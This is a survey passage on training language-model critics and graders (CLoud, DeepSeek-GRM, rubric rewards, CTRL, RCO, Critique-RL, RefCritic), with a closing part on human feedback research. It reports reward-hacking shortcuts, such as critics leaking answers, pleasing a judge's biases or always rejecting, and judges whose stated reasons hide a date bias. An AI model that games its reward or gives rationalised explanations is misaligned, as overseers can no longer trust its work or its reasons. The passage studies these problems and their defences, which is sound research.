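Across four benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9%, and a score-only grader built on the same model averaged 68.6%. When Liu and colleagues left out the principles, DeepSeek-GRM's average fell to 67.5%, so writing critiques without principles worked less well than writing none. Running the grader 32 times and adding up the scores raised the average to 71.0%, because each run could use different principles. The average reached 72.8% when a second model picked the better half of the runs. Repeating a score-only grader doesn't help, because it gives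 the same number every time.

DeepSeek-GRM did much worse than the score-only grader on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, scoring 59.8% to the grader's 66.7%. With 32 runs and the second model, it reached 63.2%. It made up for this in the average mainly on another benchmark, RMB, where it led by 69.0% to 57.9%.

Both of these teams also trained their own versions of CLoud, which gives a better idea of how far its benefit carries over.

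| Grader | Tested by | Test | Gain over a score-only grader (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud, 8B | Ankner and colleagues | RewardBench | +4.65 |
| CLoud, 70B | Ankner and colleagues | RewardBench | +5.84 |
| CLoud, 70B | Yu and colleagues | RewardBench | +1.2 |
| CLoud, 27B | Liu and colleagues | Four benchmarks | +0.1 |
| Critic-RM, 70B | Yu and colleagues | RewardBench | +3.2 to +4.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, one run | Liu and colleagues | Four benchmarks | +1.3 |
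| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, 32 runs and second model | Liu and colleagues | Four benchmarks | +4.2 |

CLoud's advantage almost disappears in the fourth row. The training data and underlying models differed, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. Still, writing a critique seems to improve a well-trained grader by a few points at most, and making the grader larger can help as much. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a far larger model that writes no critiques, scored 92.0% on RewardBench, above Critic-RM's best result of 91.0%.

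A bad critique can also mislead the grader that reads it. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained a 7B grader with critiques from various models. On reasoning questions, the grader scored 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques from the small Llama-2-7B-Chat. A 35B grader improved from 71.8% to 73.9% with the small model's critiques, perhaps because it could judge well enough to discount the bad ones.

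### A right score without useful advice

To support a score, a critique has to include a point that is true of the worse answer and not of the better one. This is different from telling the receiver what to change. For example, a grader might compare the answer of 45 km/h with one that gives only "40 km/h", with no working.

| Comment on the answer of 45 km/h | Does it justify a lower score than 40 km/h gets? | Can the receiver act on it? |
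|---|---|---|
| "This is the usual wrong answer to a well-known puzzle." | Yes | No, except by ruling out 45 |
| "Write out how long each leg takes before you give an average." | No, because the other answer doesn't do this either | Yes |
| "The plain average ignores that the car spends twice as long at 30 km/h." | Yes | Yes |

A grader could give the right score from the comment about the well-known puzzle alone, but that comment gives the receiver little more information than "Wrong." The advice about the legs would probably lead the receiver to 40 km/h, but a grader who saw only that advice would have to mark both answers down equally.

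*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards its critic for the revisions that follow its critiques, describes the critiques of CLoud and Critic-RM as mainly a by-product of the score. Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They tested how accurately several critics judged solutions as right or wrong, then had the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, use each critic's comments to correct the solutions. The table gives the results for two of the five kinds of task. The F1 scores measure the accuracy of the critics' verdicts.

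| Critic | Maths: verdicts (F1) | Maths: right after correction | Common sense: verdicts (F1) | Common sense: right after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, not trained as a grader | 88.5 | 57.3% | 65.5 | 59.3% |
| CLoud | 90.4 | 68.5% | 70.2 | 50.2% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 96.1 | 72.5% | 75.3 | 57.0% |

In maths, the more accurate graders also led to more correct answers. On common-sense questions, both trained graders judged better than the untrained Llama, but the receiver got fewer answers correct. This may be because a low score in maths is usually due to a faulty step, which is also what the receiver has to change. On a common-sense question, a grader may only need to notice that an answer is implausible.

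Across all five kinds of task, Critic-RM's critiques led to 74.3% correct answers, compared with 67.0% for the untrained Llama's. Its critiques are therefore more than a by-product of scoring. The comparison doesn't include a receiver that got no critique, so part of each figure may come from having a second attempt.

### Criteria, comments and sums

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task. It makes the grader answer the same questions about every output, which leaves less room for a vague overall impression. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a good reference answer to work from. Each criterion has a weight w, and c is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

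reward = sum of (w × c) ÷ sum of w

Here is an invented rubric for the car problem that uses the paper's labels and weights. Answer A reads "The car takes 2 hours out and 1 hour back, so the average is 120 / 3 = 42 km/h." Answer B reads "Total distance divided by total time gives 40."

| Criterion | Label and weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the result 40 | Essential, 1.0 | No | Yes |
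| Divides total distance by total time | Essential, 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the plain average of the speeds | Pitfall, 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Works out the time for each leg | Important, 0.7 | Yes | No |
| States the unit | Optional, 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 |

A developer can turn a failed criterion into a comment with little rewriting. For answer B, the comments would be "Work out the time for each leg" and "State the unit." These are forward-looking because a criterion describes what a good answer contains. But they don't show where the problem is, and a criterion based on a reference answer may give the solution away. For example, "Reach the result 40" is an answer-revealing critique of answer A, whose author only needs to know that the last division is wrong.

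Both answers get a total of 0.74, although A is wrong and B is right, and a receiver that learns only from the reward can't identify which criterion it failed. Changing the weights would give these two answers different scores, but it would also give the same score to other answers that differ in quality.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for one overall score, which worked best. A judge given all the criteria can weigh a wrong result more heavily than a missing unit and missing times combined. The researchers found that fixed sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

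Models trained on overall scores based on rubrics did up to 31% better (relative) on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, than models trained on a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Models trained with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse because the list missed what each question required.

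Another experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge used to give rewards | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the output | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by people | 34.8% |

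Seeing a good answer helped the judge about as much as having a rubric, and a rubric based on a good answer helped most. The experiment supports using criteria to grade, but all five judges passed along only a number, so it doesn't test whether failed criteria are useful as comments.

Rubrics can be useful even when there is an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work on mathematics in which the rubric penalises spurious steps that a check of the final answer would miss. A solution that calculates the plain average but then gives 40 km/h as its answer would lose points under such a rubric.

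### A reason and a suggestion for each criterion

*CriticGen* keeps the criteria apart instead of adding them up. One model reads a question and an answer and writes a rubric for that particular answer, with 8.4 criteria on average. A second model takes one criterion at a time and writes a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggestion and a new version of the answer. For the car problem, its output might look like this:

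| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The method takes account of the time at each speed |
| Score | 0 |
| Reason | The step (30 + 60) / 2 gives both speeds equal weight |
| Suggestion | Replace this step with total distance divided by total time |
| New answer | 120 km / 3 h = 40 km/h |

The suggestion has to specify an edit and its content, so "improve the method" wouldn't qualify. People rated these rubrics as more relevant to the answer than a fixed list of nine criteria (3.97 against 3.33 out of 5) and slightly better at covering the answer's likely faults (4.24 against 4.03).

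The trained model was built on Qwen2.5-7B. It improved 73.17% of answers and made 6.72% worse, while Qwen2.5-7B without the special training improved 69.49% and made 10.76% worse. Untrained models two to four times as large were about as good as the trained model when they worked from the same criteria. Ministral-3-14B improved 73.79% of answers, and Qwen2.5-32B made only 4.32% worse.

GPT-5 wrote the training examples and also judged the revisions, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. The researchers kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as GPT-5. That makes the training scores more trustworthy, but GPT-5 still judged the final results alone.

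Leaving the reasons out of training made the revisions much less successful but hardly affected the scores, which the model writes first. Their correlation with the reference scores fell only from 0.941 to 0.932. A model trained to write only the new answer improved 62.4%, about the same as models trained without the reasons or without the suggestions, so neither helped without the other.

### Whether the written reasons explain the score

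A grader can give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with its score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features that determined the judgement, and rationalised if it persuades people but cites features that didn't determine it. Nobody can read a model's true reasons directly, so the paper proposes a substitute test in which researchers keep the texts the same and change an irrelevant cue. The grader fails if its judgement or explanation changes.

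In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on six models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge chose between the two answers in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a reason for each choice. The researchers labelled one answer in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. The table shows how far the swap shifted the judges' choices towards the answer labelled as new, and how often their reasons mentioned the date.

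| Judge | Explanations: shift (points) | Explanations: date mentioned | Stories: shift (points) | Stories: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it for factual explanations but were no less biased. Someone who read only the models' reasons would have missed most of the effect. The same could happen with other biases, such as a grader's preference for its own text.

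The required format put the choice before the reason, so these judges were explaining decisions they had already made. CLoud and DeepSeek-GRM write the critique first, so it can affect the score, but it may not. Liu and colleagues found that CLoud's scores varied little between runs even when its critiques changed a lot. The critiques may have reached the same verdict in different words, or the reward head may have relied mostly on the answer itself. The critiques must have had some effect on the reward head, since training it on another model's critiques lowered its accuracy.

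Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared AI graders' reasons with those of human experts in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split the experts' comments on pairs of answers into separate points and had each model list five reasons before giving its verdict. Another model then matched these reasons to the experts' points, counting each reason at most once. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' only about half as well as o3's did.

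In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred the second of two responses. The human expert had found that the first response exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, and o3 found both faults. o3-mini's reasons included the second response's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading. o3-mini would score as well as o3 for choosing between the responses, but its critique would be harmful as feedback, because a model that received it could add the emoji and the heading and leave every advertisement too long.

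Training graders only on whether their verdicts were correct made their reasons less like people's. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied two rewards, one for the verdict (1 or 0) and one for the reasons, so that a correct verdict got no reward if none of its reasons matched people's. The reward for reasons also depends on their order. A grader that finds three of four human points gets 0.75 if it lists them first, but about 0.36 if it puts two irrelevant reasons ahead of them. Training on the combined reward raised the match with human reasons from 25% to 37%, and raised accuracy on two benchmarks by an average of 5% over training on verdicts alone. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the soundness of a grader's reasons helped predict how well a model trained with that grader would turn out, beyond what the accuracy of its verdicts predicted.

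Limiting a grader to five reasons hides how much filler it would otherwise write. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead splits the whole critique into a list of claims, keeping vague praise, unsupported assertions and repetitions.

A critique that agrees with people's is not necessarily faithful, because a grader could learn to list the reasons an expert would give and still score by something else. For graders that write the critique before the score, a more direct test of faithfulness would be to delete the main objection from a finished critique, or replace it with a false one, and see whether the score changes.

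## Training critics by the revisions they produce

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its comments, and graders such as CLoud learn from the scores that their critiques support. A critic meant to help with revision can learn from the revisions its critiques produce. Developers give each critique to the receiver, score the revision, and train the critic to write more critiques like those that led to higher scores. This way, they don't have to decide in advance whether a good critique is short, detailed or polite.

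### The training loop

Most methods of this kind follow the same steps:

1. A receiver, whose weights usually stay fixed, writes a first output for an instruction.
2. The critic writes several different critiques of that output.
3. The receiver revises the output one or more times with each critique.
4. A set of tests, an answer key or a judge model scores the revisions. A critique's reward is the average score of its revisions.
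5. Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the critic from drifting too far from its starting version.

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the answer 45 km/h in the car problem, where the right answer is 40 km/h. The table shows invented results for a receiver that revises once per critique and one that revises eight times per critique. The advantage is calculated as for TAISCORE, comparing each critique's reward with the average of the four.

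| Critique | One revision | Advantage | Right out of eight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plain average ignores the time at each speed. Divide total distance by total time." | Right | +1 | 7 | +1.57 |
| "Check your reasoning." | Right | +1 | 3 | +0.17 |
| "Use the geometric mean." | Wrong | −1 | 0 | −0.87 |
| "Add the waiting time at the turning point." | Wrong | −1 | 0 | −0.87 |

If each critique is scored by a single revision, a vague critique such as "Check your reasoning" can earn as much credit as one that explains the fault, because the receiver may succeed by luck. Scoring each critique by eight revisions helps distinguish the two, but it takes eight times as much work. In *RefCritic*, the critic writes eight critiques and the receiver revises eight times with each, so a single answer can require 64 revisions. If all the revisions are right, or all are wrong, the critiques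 get the same score, so their advantages are zero and the critic learns nothing from the problem.

### Word overlap and code tests

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained an early critic of this kind. The critic gave feedback to GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size that the researchers could use but not retrain. It first learned to imitate existing critiques, such as one a person wrote about a plan for loading a dishwasher: "One cannot put soap in the dispenser without first opening it." Reinforcement learning then trained it to give advice that GPT-3 could use.

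For plans and summaries, the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Akyürek and colleagues report that their method improved text-similarity scores by up to 10% (relative) over other ways of producing critiques. Overlap is quick to calculate, but a wrong answer can still score highly. If the reference is "The average speed is 40 km/h", a revision that reads "The average speed is 45 km/h" matches five of its six words.

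*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* instead scores critiques with code tests. Its method, CTRL, gives a critique a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic and receiver both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model.

Few of the untrained model's critiques led to working programs, so the researchers first gave it hints based on test results. If a program passed, they suggested brief praise. If it failed every test, they suggested starting over, and if it failed only some, they showed the model an input with the expected and actual outputs. They then trained the model to write the same critiques without the hints, before training it further with reinforcement learning.

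The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems on which 7.88% of the first programs were right. The paper reports repaired and spoiled programs as shares of all programs. Dividing the repaired share by the share of first programs that were wrong gives the fix rate, and dividing the spoiled share by the share that were right gives the break rate.

| Critic | Right after revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
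|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.5% | 23% |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.8% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 5.1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, untrained as a critic | 10.67% | 5.3% | 26% |

Reinforcement learning improved on imitation by 3.4 points, and about 2.2 of those came from breaking fewer correct programs. GPT-4o's critiques led to slightly more repairs than the trained critic's, but also to more than twice as many broken programs. The trained critic's low break rate matters more when the receiver revises repeatedly. After five rounds, 16.24% of programs were correct with the trained critic, compared with 12.48% with GPT-4o.

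The benefit carried over only partly to another model. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, the trained critic raised its CodeContests score from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained critic (33.39%) than with the untrained version (35.36%).

### Critique utility

Open-ended tasks have no tests to run. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* therefore has a judge model compare each revision with the first output. Its method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), rewards a critic by critique utility:

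critique utility = (wins for the revision + ½ × ties) ÷ number of comparisons

The critic writes four critiques of each output, and the receiver revises the output five times with each critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the first output twice, swapping their order, because judges can favour a text for its position. If the judge prefers the revision in six of a critique's ten comparisons, calls two ties and prefers the first output in two, the critique utility is 0.7.

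RCO uses these values to set a target for each critique's probability. If p(c) is the probability that the starting critic writes critique c, the target is

p(c) × exp(utility ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the average of exp(utility ÷ β) over the four critiques, and a smaller β makes training respond more strongly to differences in utility. With β = 1 and utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the target probabilities are 1.44, 0.97, 0.87 and 0.72 times the critiques' previous probabilities. Adding 0.1 to all four utilities would not change these targets, because Z would grow by the same factor as each exponential. The critic therefore gets no credit for an improvement that the receiver would make with any critique.

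The researchers compared RCO with a more direct method, in which the same judge read pairs of critiques and chose the better one. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on those choices and another on critique utility. Five Llama models acted as receivers, and GPT-4 replaced Qwen as the judge in the final test.

| What the receivers had | Critique utility (× 100) | MATH, right | GSM8K, right |
|---|---|---|---|
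| First outputs only | – | 17.1% | 42.1% |
| A request to revise, without a critique | 72.6 | 22.9% | 54.4% |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 21.9% | 60.8% |
| Critic trained on critique utility | 84.3 | 32.3% | 71.0% |

The critic trained on preferred critiques scored no higher on critique utility than a plain request to revise. The maths results are stronger evidence for RCO because they rely on known answers rather than a judge's preferences. However, they don't separate wrong answers that were corrected from right answers that were made wrong.

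People's preferences showed a similar gap between liking a critique and benefiting from it. In a comparison of 200 critiques from each critic, people preferred RCO's critiques in 38% of cases and those of the critic trained on preferred critiques in 29.5%. They preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques in 47.5% of cases and those based on the other critic's in 27%. A developer who trained on the critiques that readers liked would have missed much of the difference in revisions.

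### Why revisions alone can teach poor judgement

A critic trained on the receiver's revisions can be rewarded for a false critique or go unrewarded for a correct one. If it rejects a correct answer of 40 km/h and the receiver keeps the answer anyway, the critic gets full reward. If it rightly rejects an answer to an olympiad problem that the receiver can't solve, it gets no reward, just as it would have if it had approved the answer.

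*Critique-RL* tested three rewards based only on the receiver's answers. The critic was Qwen2.5-3B, and the tasks were school maths problems.

| First answer → revision | Right revision | Change | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "right revision" and "change" rewards made the critic too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but barely improved at repairing wrong ones. With the "correction" reward, it repaired more wrong answers but was more likely to spoil right ones. Under all three rewards, the critic became better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other kind. The researchers suggest that the rewards don't directly assess the critic's verdict because they depend entirely on what the receiver writes.

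A short calculation shows how the reward can push a critic in either direction. Let q be the probability that an answer is wrong, as far as the critic can tell, and let f and b again be the fix and break rates after an objection. Let L be the reward lost when a right answer becomes wrong. Objecting then pays when

q > L × b ÷ (f + L × b)

L is 1 for the "right revision" and "change" rewards, and 0.2 for "correction". At the invented rates used earlier (f = 1/2 and b = 1/3), the critic should object when its estimated probability of an error is above 40% under the first two rewards, and above 12% under "correction". If the receiver can repair only one wrong answer in ten, the 40% threshold rises to 77%. The critic may then approve many answers it rates as probably wrong.

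CTRL's results partly fit this account. Most of its critic's improvement at judging programs came from imitating critiques written with test results, which raised the average of its F1 scores for passing and failing programs from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning on revisions raised that average only to 69.1, improving the score for one class by 3.8 points and lowering the other by 2.4. Yet the break rate fell sharply during the same training, so a revision reward can make a critic less harmful without making its verdicts much more accurate.

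### Rewarding the verdict as well

*Critique-RL* trains judgement first. In its first stage, a critique earns 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if not, and the receiver doesn't revise at all. In the second stage, the reward is

reward = 1 if the revision is right + w × (1 if the verdict is right)

A penalty also discourages the critic from moving away from the judgement it learned in the first stage. The paper gives w as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix. With w = 0.9, the thresholds of 40% and 77% would move to about 47% and 55%, much closer to the 50% at which an honest critic would switch from approval to objection. The critic also learns from the verdict reward when every revision fails, because the reward still distinguishes a correct objection from a missed error.

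The next table shows how much each part of the training contributed to performance on MATH, a set of competition math problems, when the critic and receiver both came from Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training of the critic | Right after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Imitation, then revision reward (CTRL's method) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Imitation, then verdict reward | 45.9% | 78.7% |
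| Imitation, then verdict reward, then revision reward alone | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Imitation, then both rewards together | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Imitation, then verdict reward, then both | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Rewarding the critic for its verdicts helped the receiver about as much as rewarding it for the revisions, although the verdict reward did not depend on whether the advice was useful. Combining the two rewards worked better than either alone. Training judgement first added only one point over using both rewards from the start, so the combination seems to matter more than the order. On another test, AQuA, the difference was 2.8 points.

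With a 7-billion-parameter critic and receiver, the full method raised accuracy on three maths datasets by an average of 9.02 points over the first outputs. The gain was about 12 points each on MATH and GSM8K but 2.4 on AQuA. A developer could instead train the receiver. On MATH, ordinary reinforcement learning brought the 7B receiver to 49.8%, and SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself, brought it to 56.5%. With a trained critic and no further training of its own, the receiver reached 58.4%.

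These gains include any improvement the receiver would have made on a second attempt without a critique, and one of the paper's tests suggests that this can be large. The receiver, a small reasoning model, first answered 21.6% of TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, correctly. A critic trained only by imitation gave correct verdicts on just 24.4% of the receiver's answers, little better than if it had approved everything, yet accuracy still rose to 29.8% after revision. The *Critique-RL* critic gave correct verdicts on 51.1%, but accuracy after revision was less than one point higher, at 30.4%.

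*RefCritic* reached a two-part reward from the other direction. Its researchers began with critics that judged well but gave poor advice. Imitation training raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-14B critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6% on AIME 2025, a maths competition. The receiver had solved 14.4% of the problems unaided and solved only 15.0% with that critic's help. According to the paper, the critic often offered vague suggestions or restated the problem. Its reward has these values:

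| First answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 + λ × share of revisions that are right |

When λ is 1 and six of eight revisions succeed, a correct objection earns a reward of 1.75. Only objections can earn the extra reward, which somewhat encourages the critic to object. If three-quarters of the revisions are expected to succeed, objecting has the higher expected reward once the estimated probability of an error exceeds about 36%. The critic was trained for 600 steps with λ at 0, which saves computing time because it requires no revisions, and then for 300 steps with λ at 1.

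They also ran 300 further steps with λ still at 0, which separates the effect of the revision reward from that of longer training.

| Training of the Qwen2.5-14B critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward, 600 steps | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, 900 steps | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward for 600 steps, then both for 300 | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

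The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, and the verdict reward accounted for most of the rest of the gain. The receiver revises only when the critic objects, so better verdicts alone leave more right answers unchanged and send more wrong ones back for revision. For a second critic, built on a reasoning model, adding the revision reward raised the score by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and lowered it slightly on the other two sets. That model may already have given usable advice once it had found the error.

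### A critic for tasks with many steps

An action in an interactive task is harder to mark than an answer to a maths problem, because a mistake may show its effect only many actions later. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained critics for three simulated settings: online shopping, school science experiments and crafting items in a Minecraft-like game. Before each move, the receiver proposes several actions. The critic assesses whether each one helps with the task, is allowed and avoids unnecessary steps. It then grades each action from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and suggests a revision, and the receiver writes the action it will take.

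Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI) filters critiques by success instead of giving them a graded reward. GPT-4 writes critiques while looking at an expert's solution to the task. The researchers keep a critique only if the receiver then completes the task, and they train a small critic to imitate the ones they keep. The table shows average scores out of 100 with an untrained Llama-3-8B as the receiver.

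| Critic | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.65 |
| The receiver itself | 10.19 |
| GPT-4o | 32.28 |
| Trained 8B critic | 61.44 |

The small critic beat GPT-4o by 29 points, but it had learned from critiques informed by expert solutions to the same kinds of task, while GPT-4o had none at test time. Some of the critic's advantage therefore comes from knowing the games and the shop. When the receiver was trained directly on expert solutions, it scored 51.66 without any critic. The result for science experiments is especially uncertain because the paper lists 350 training examples from that benchmark's test set.

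Yang and colleagues also train the receiver to use the advice. They collect runs in which it succeeded with the critic's help, including the critiques and the actions that followed, and train it on them. They repeat the process three times, because the changed receiver will propose different actions and need practice with different comments. Each round starts from the original model to avoid overfitting and includes ordinary conversations to preserve its general abilities. The critic doesn't change during these rounds.

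### How the wording changes

*Critique-RL* shows critiques of the same wrong answers from different points in training. In one example, the critic trained only by imitation finds no error, so the receiver repeats its mistake. After the full training, the critic identifies the error and explains how to change the solution, and the receiver corrects it. In another example, the critic notices the error after the first of the two training stages but gives poor advice, and the revision is wrong. After the second stage, it also suggests a fix that works.

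A critique by the trained CTRL critic shows the sort of comment that a revision reward can favour. The task was to check that every odd position in a list holds an odd number, but the program also required even numbers in even positions. The critic pointed out the unwanted requirement and told the receiver what to test, without writing the code: "the function should directly check if the number at each odd index is odd".

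Another CTRL critique was partly wrong about the bug. The program had to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. It counted the substrings that met each condition and added the two totals, so it counted those that met both conditions twice. The critic mentioned this overlap but also wrongly claimed that the program skipped some substrings. It then advised the receiver to "Use nested loops to iterate over all possible substrings", which would give the right count, though slowly. A reward for passing tests can therefore reinforce a mistaken explanation if the accompanying remedy works.

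Advice of this kind may have contributed to an increase in timeouts with CTRL. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of programs ran out of time after revision with the trained critic, up from 10.5% of first programs. The trained critic also led to larger rewrites than self-critique did. On CodeContests, the average similarity between the first program and the revision was 0.31 with the trained critic and 0.48 with self-critique, on a scale from 0 to 1.

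To evaluate RCO, people compared the wording of critiques directly and gave the main reason for each preference. They found RCO's critiques accurate and clear, with revision steps that were easy to follow. The critic trained on preferred critiques wrote fuller analyses, but its suggestions were vaguer and it sometimes criticised the wrong thing.

### Shortcuts that a critic can learn

A revision reward pays for anything that makes the revision score well, including things a developer wouldn't want the critic to learn.

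| Method | What earns the reward | Likely shortcut | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL4F | Overlap with a reference text | Supplying likely phrases | Penalty for drifting from the starting critic |
| CTRL | Passing every code test | Writing the program in the critique | Prompt that forbids direct solutions |
| RCO | Revisions that a judge prefers | Asking for changes that please the judge | Both orders of comparison, and a different judge for testing |
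| RefCritic | Correct verdicts and right revisions | Revealing the answer | Prompt that forbids it, and removal of leaks from the first training data |
| Critique-RL | Correct verdicts and right revisions | Revealing the answer | Review of successful critiques by GPT-4o |

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a critic can earn as much by revealing that answer as by explaining how to reach it. It can earn more if the model receiving the critique is too weak to apply a method but can copy a number. *RefCritic* includes the instruction "Do not expose any answer!" in the critic's prompt and uses rules to remove critiques that might do so from the imitation data. But the later reward doesn't penalise leaks, and the critic's average output grows from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during training. A critic that writes that much about a problem may well have solved it. The paper doesn't report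 how often the critiques contained the answer after training.

If developers masked the answer in the critic's feedback, as *Feedback Friction* does, the critic would no longer be rewarded for revealing it, but could still be rewarded for hinting at it. Developers could also have the critic answer the questions itself. If its answers are about as accurate as the receiver's revisions, the critic may be solving the questions and the receiver copying its answers.

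*Critique-RL* used GPT-4o to review 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Given the correct solutions, GPT-4o judged that 96.2% of the critiques gave the right verdict and rated 93.3% as high quality. These figures make it unlikely that the successes were mostly luck. But the sample excluded critiques that failed, and a critique that gives away the answer could still be rated highly.

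A critic trained on a judge's preferences may learn to request headings or a confident tone, which the judge favours, instead of corrections to the content. Having the judge compare texts in both orders removes only the effect of position. RCO's gains on maths and people's preference for its revisions are better evidence against this problem. When the researchers replaced the training judge, critique utility stayed between 82 and 84 out of 100 with all but the least accurate alternative. This makes it less likely that the critic learned to exploit one judge's biases, but it could still have exploited biases that the judges share.

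An experiment with news summaries in *Critique-RL* is more exposed. Summaries are neither right nor wrong, so the critic gives each one a score, and its verdict reward is

verdict reward = max(0, 1 − |critic's score − grader's score| ÷ δ)

where δ is the largest error that can still earn something. If δ is 3 and the critic gives 8 to a summary that the grader gives 6, the reward is about 0.33. Training reduced the critic's average error from 2.77 to 0.98, and the revised summaries scored higher. But the same grader supplied the rewards and measured the improvement, so the critic may partly have learned that grader's tastes. The judge behind TAISCORE also reads the critique, but a critic could learn to please that judge too.

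**Repeating one verdict.** When most of the training answers are wrong, a critic can earn most of a verdict reward by rejecting everything. Fewer than 8% of the first programs on CodeContests passed, so such a critic would be right more than 92% of the time there. To prevent this, *RefCritic* sampled eight answers to each problem, dropped problems on which all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept at most one right and one wrong answer from each of the rest. A critic that always gives the same verdict then earns only about half of the verdict reward.

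## What research on feedback between people adds

Psychologists were testing feedback on people more than a century before developers trained models as critics. Some of their questions, such as whether a comment should include the solution, also apply to models. Others arise because a comment can hurt, flatter or discourage people, who may then stop trying.

### When feedback makes people do worse

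Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 131 studies in a meta-analysis, which puts the results of separate experiments on one scale and averages them. The studies compared people who received information about their performance with people who didn't, and provided 607 comparisons in all. The scale is Cohen's d:

d = (average score with feedback − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

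Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations (d = 0.41), so a typical person with feedback did better than about 66% of the people without it. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If it is 10 points on a test, a d of 0.41 is a gain of about 4 points. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback lowered performance.

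*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) lists how the effect varied with the kind of feedback and task, based on 470 of the comparisons, which had an average d of 0.38.

| Feature | d with the feature | d without it |
|---|---|---|
| Describes changes since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Praises the work | 0.09 | 0.34 |
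| Threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Is designed to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Concerns a very complex task | 0.03 | 0.55 |

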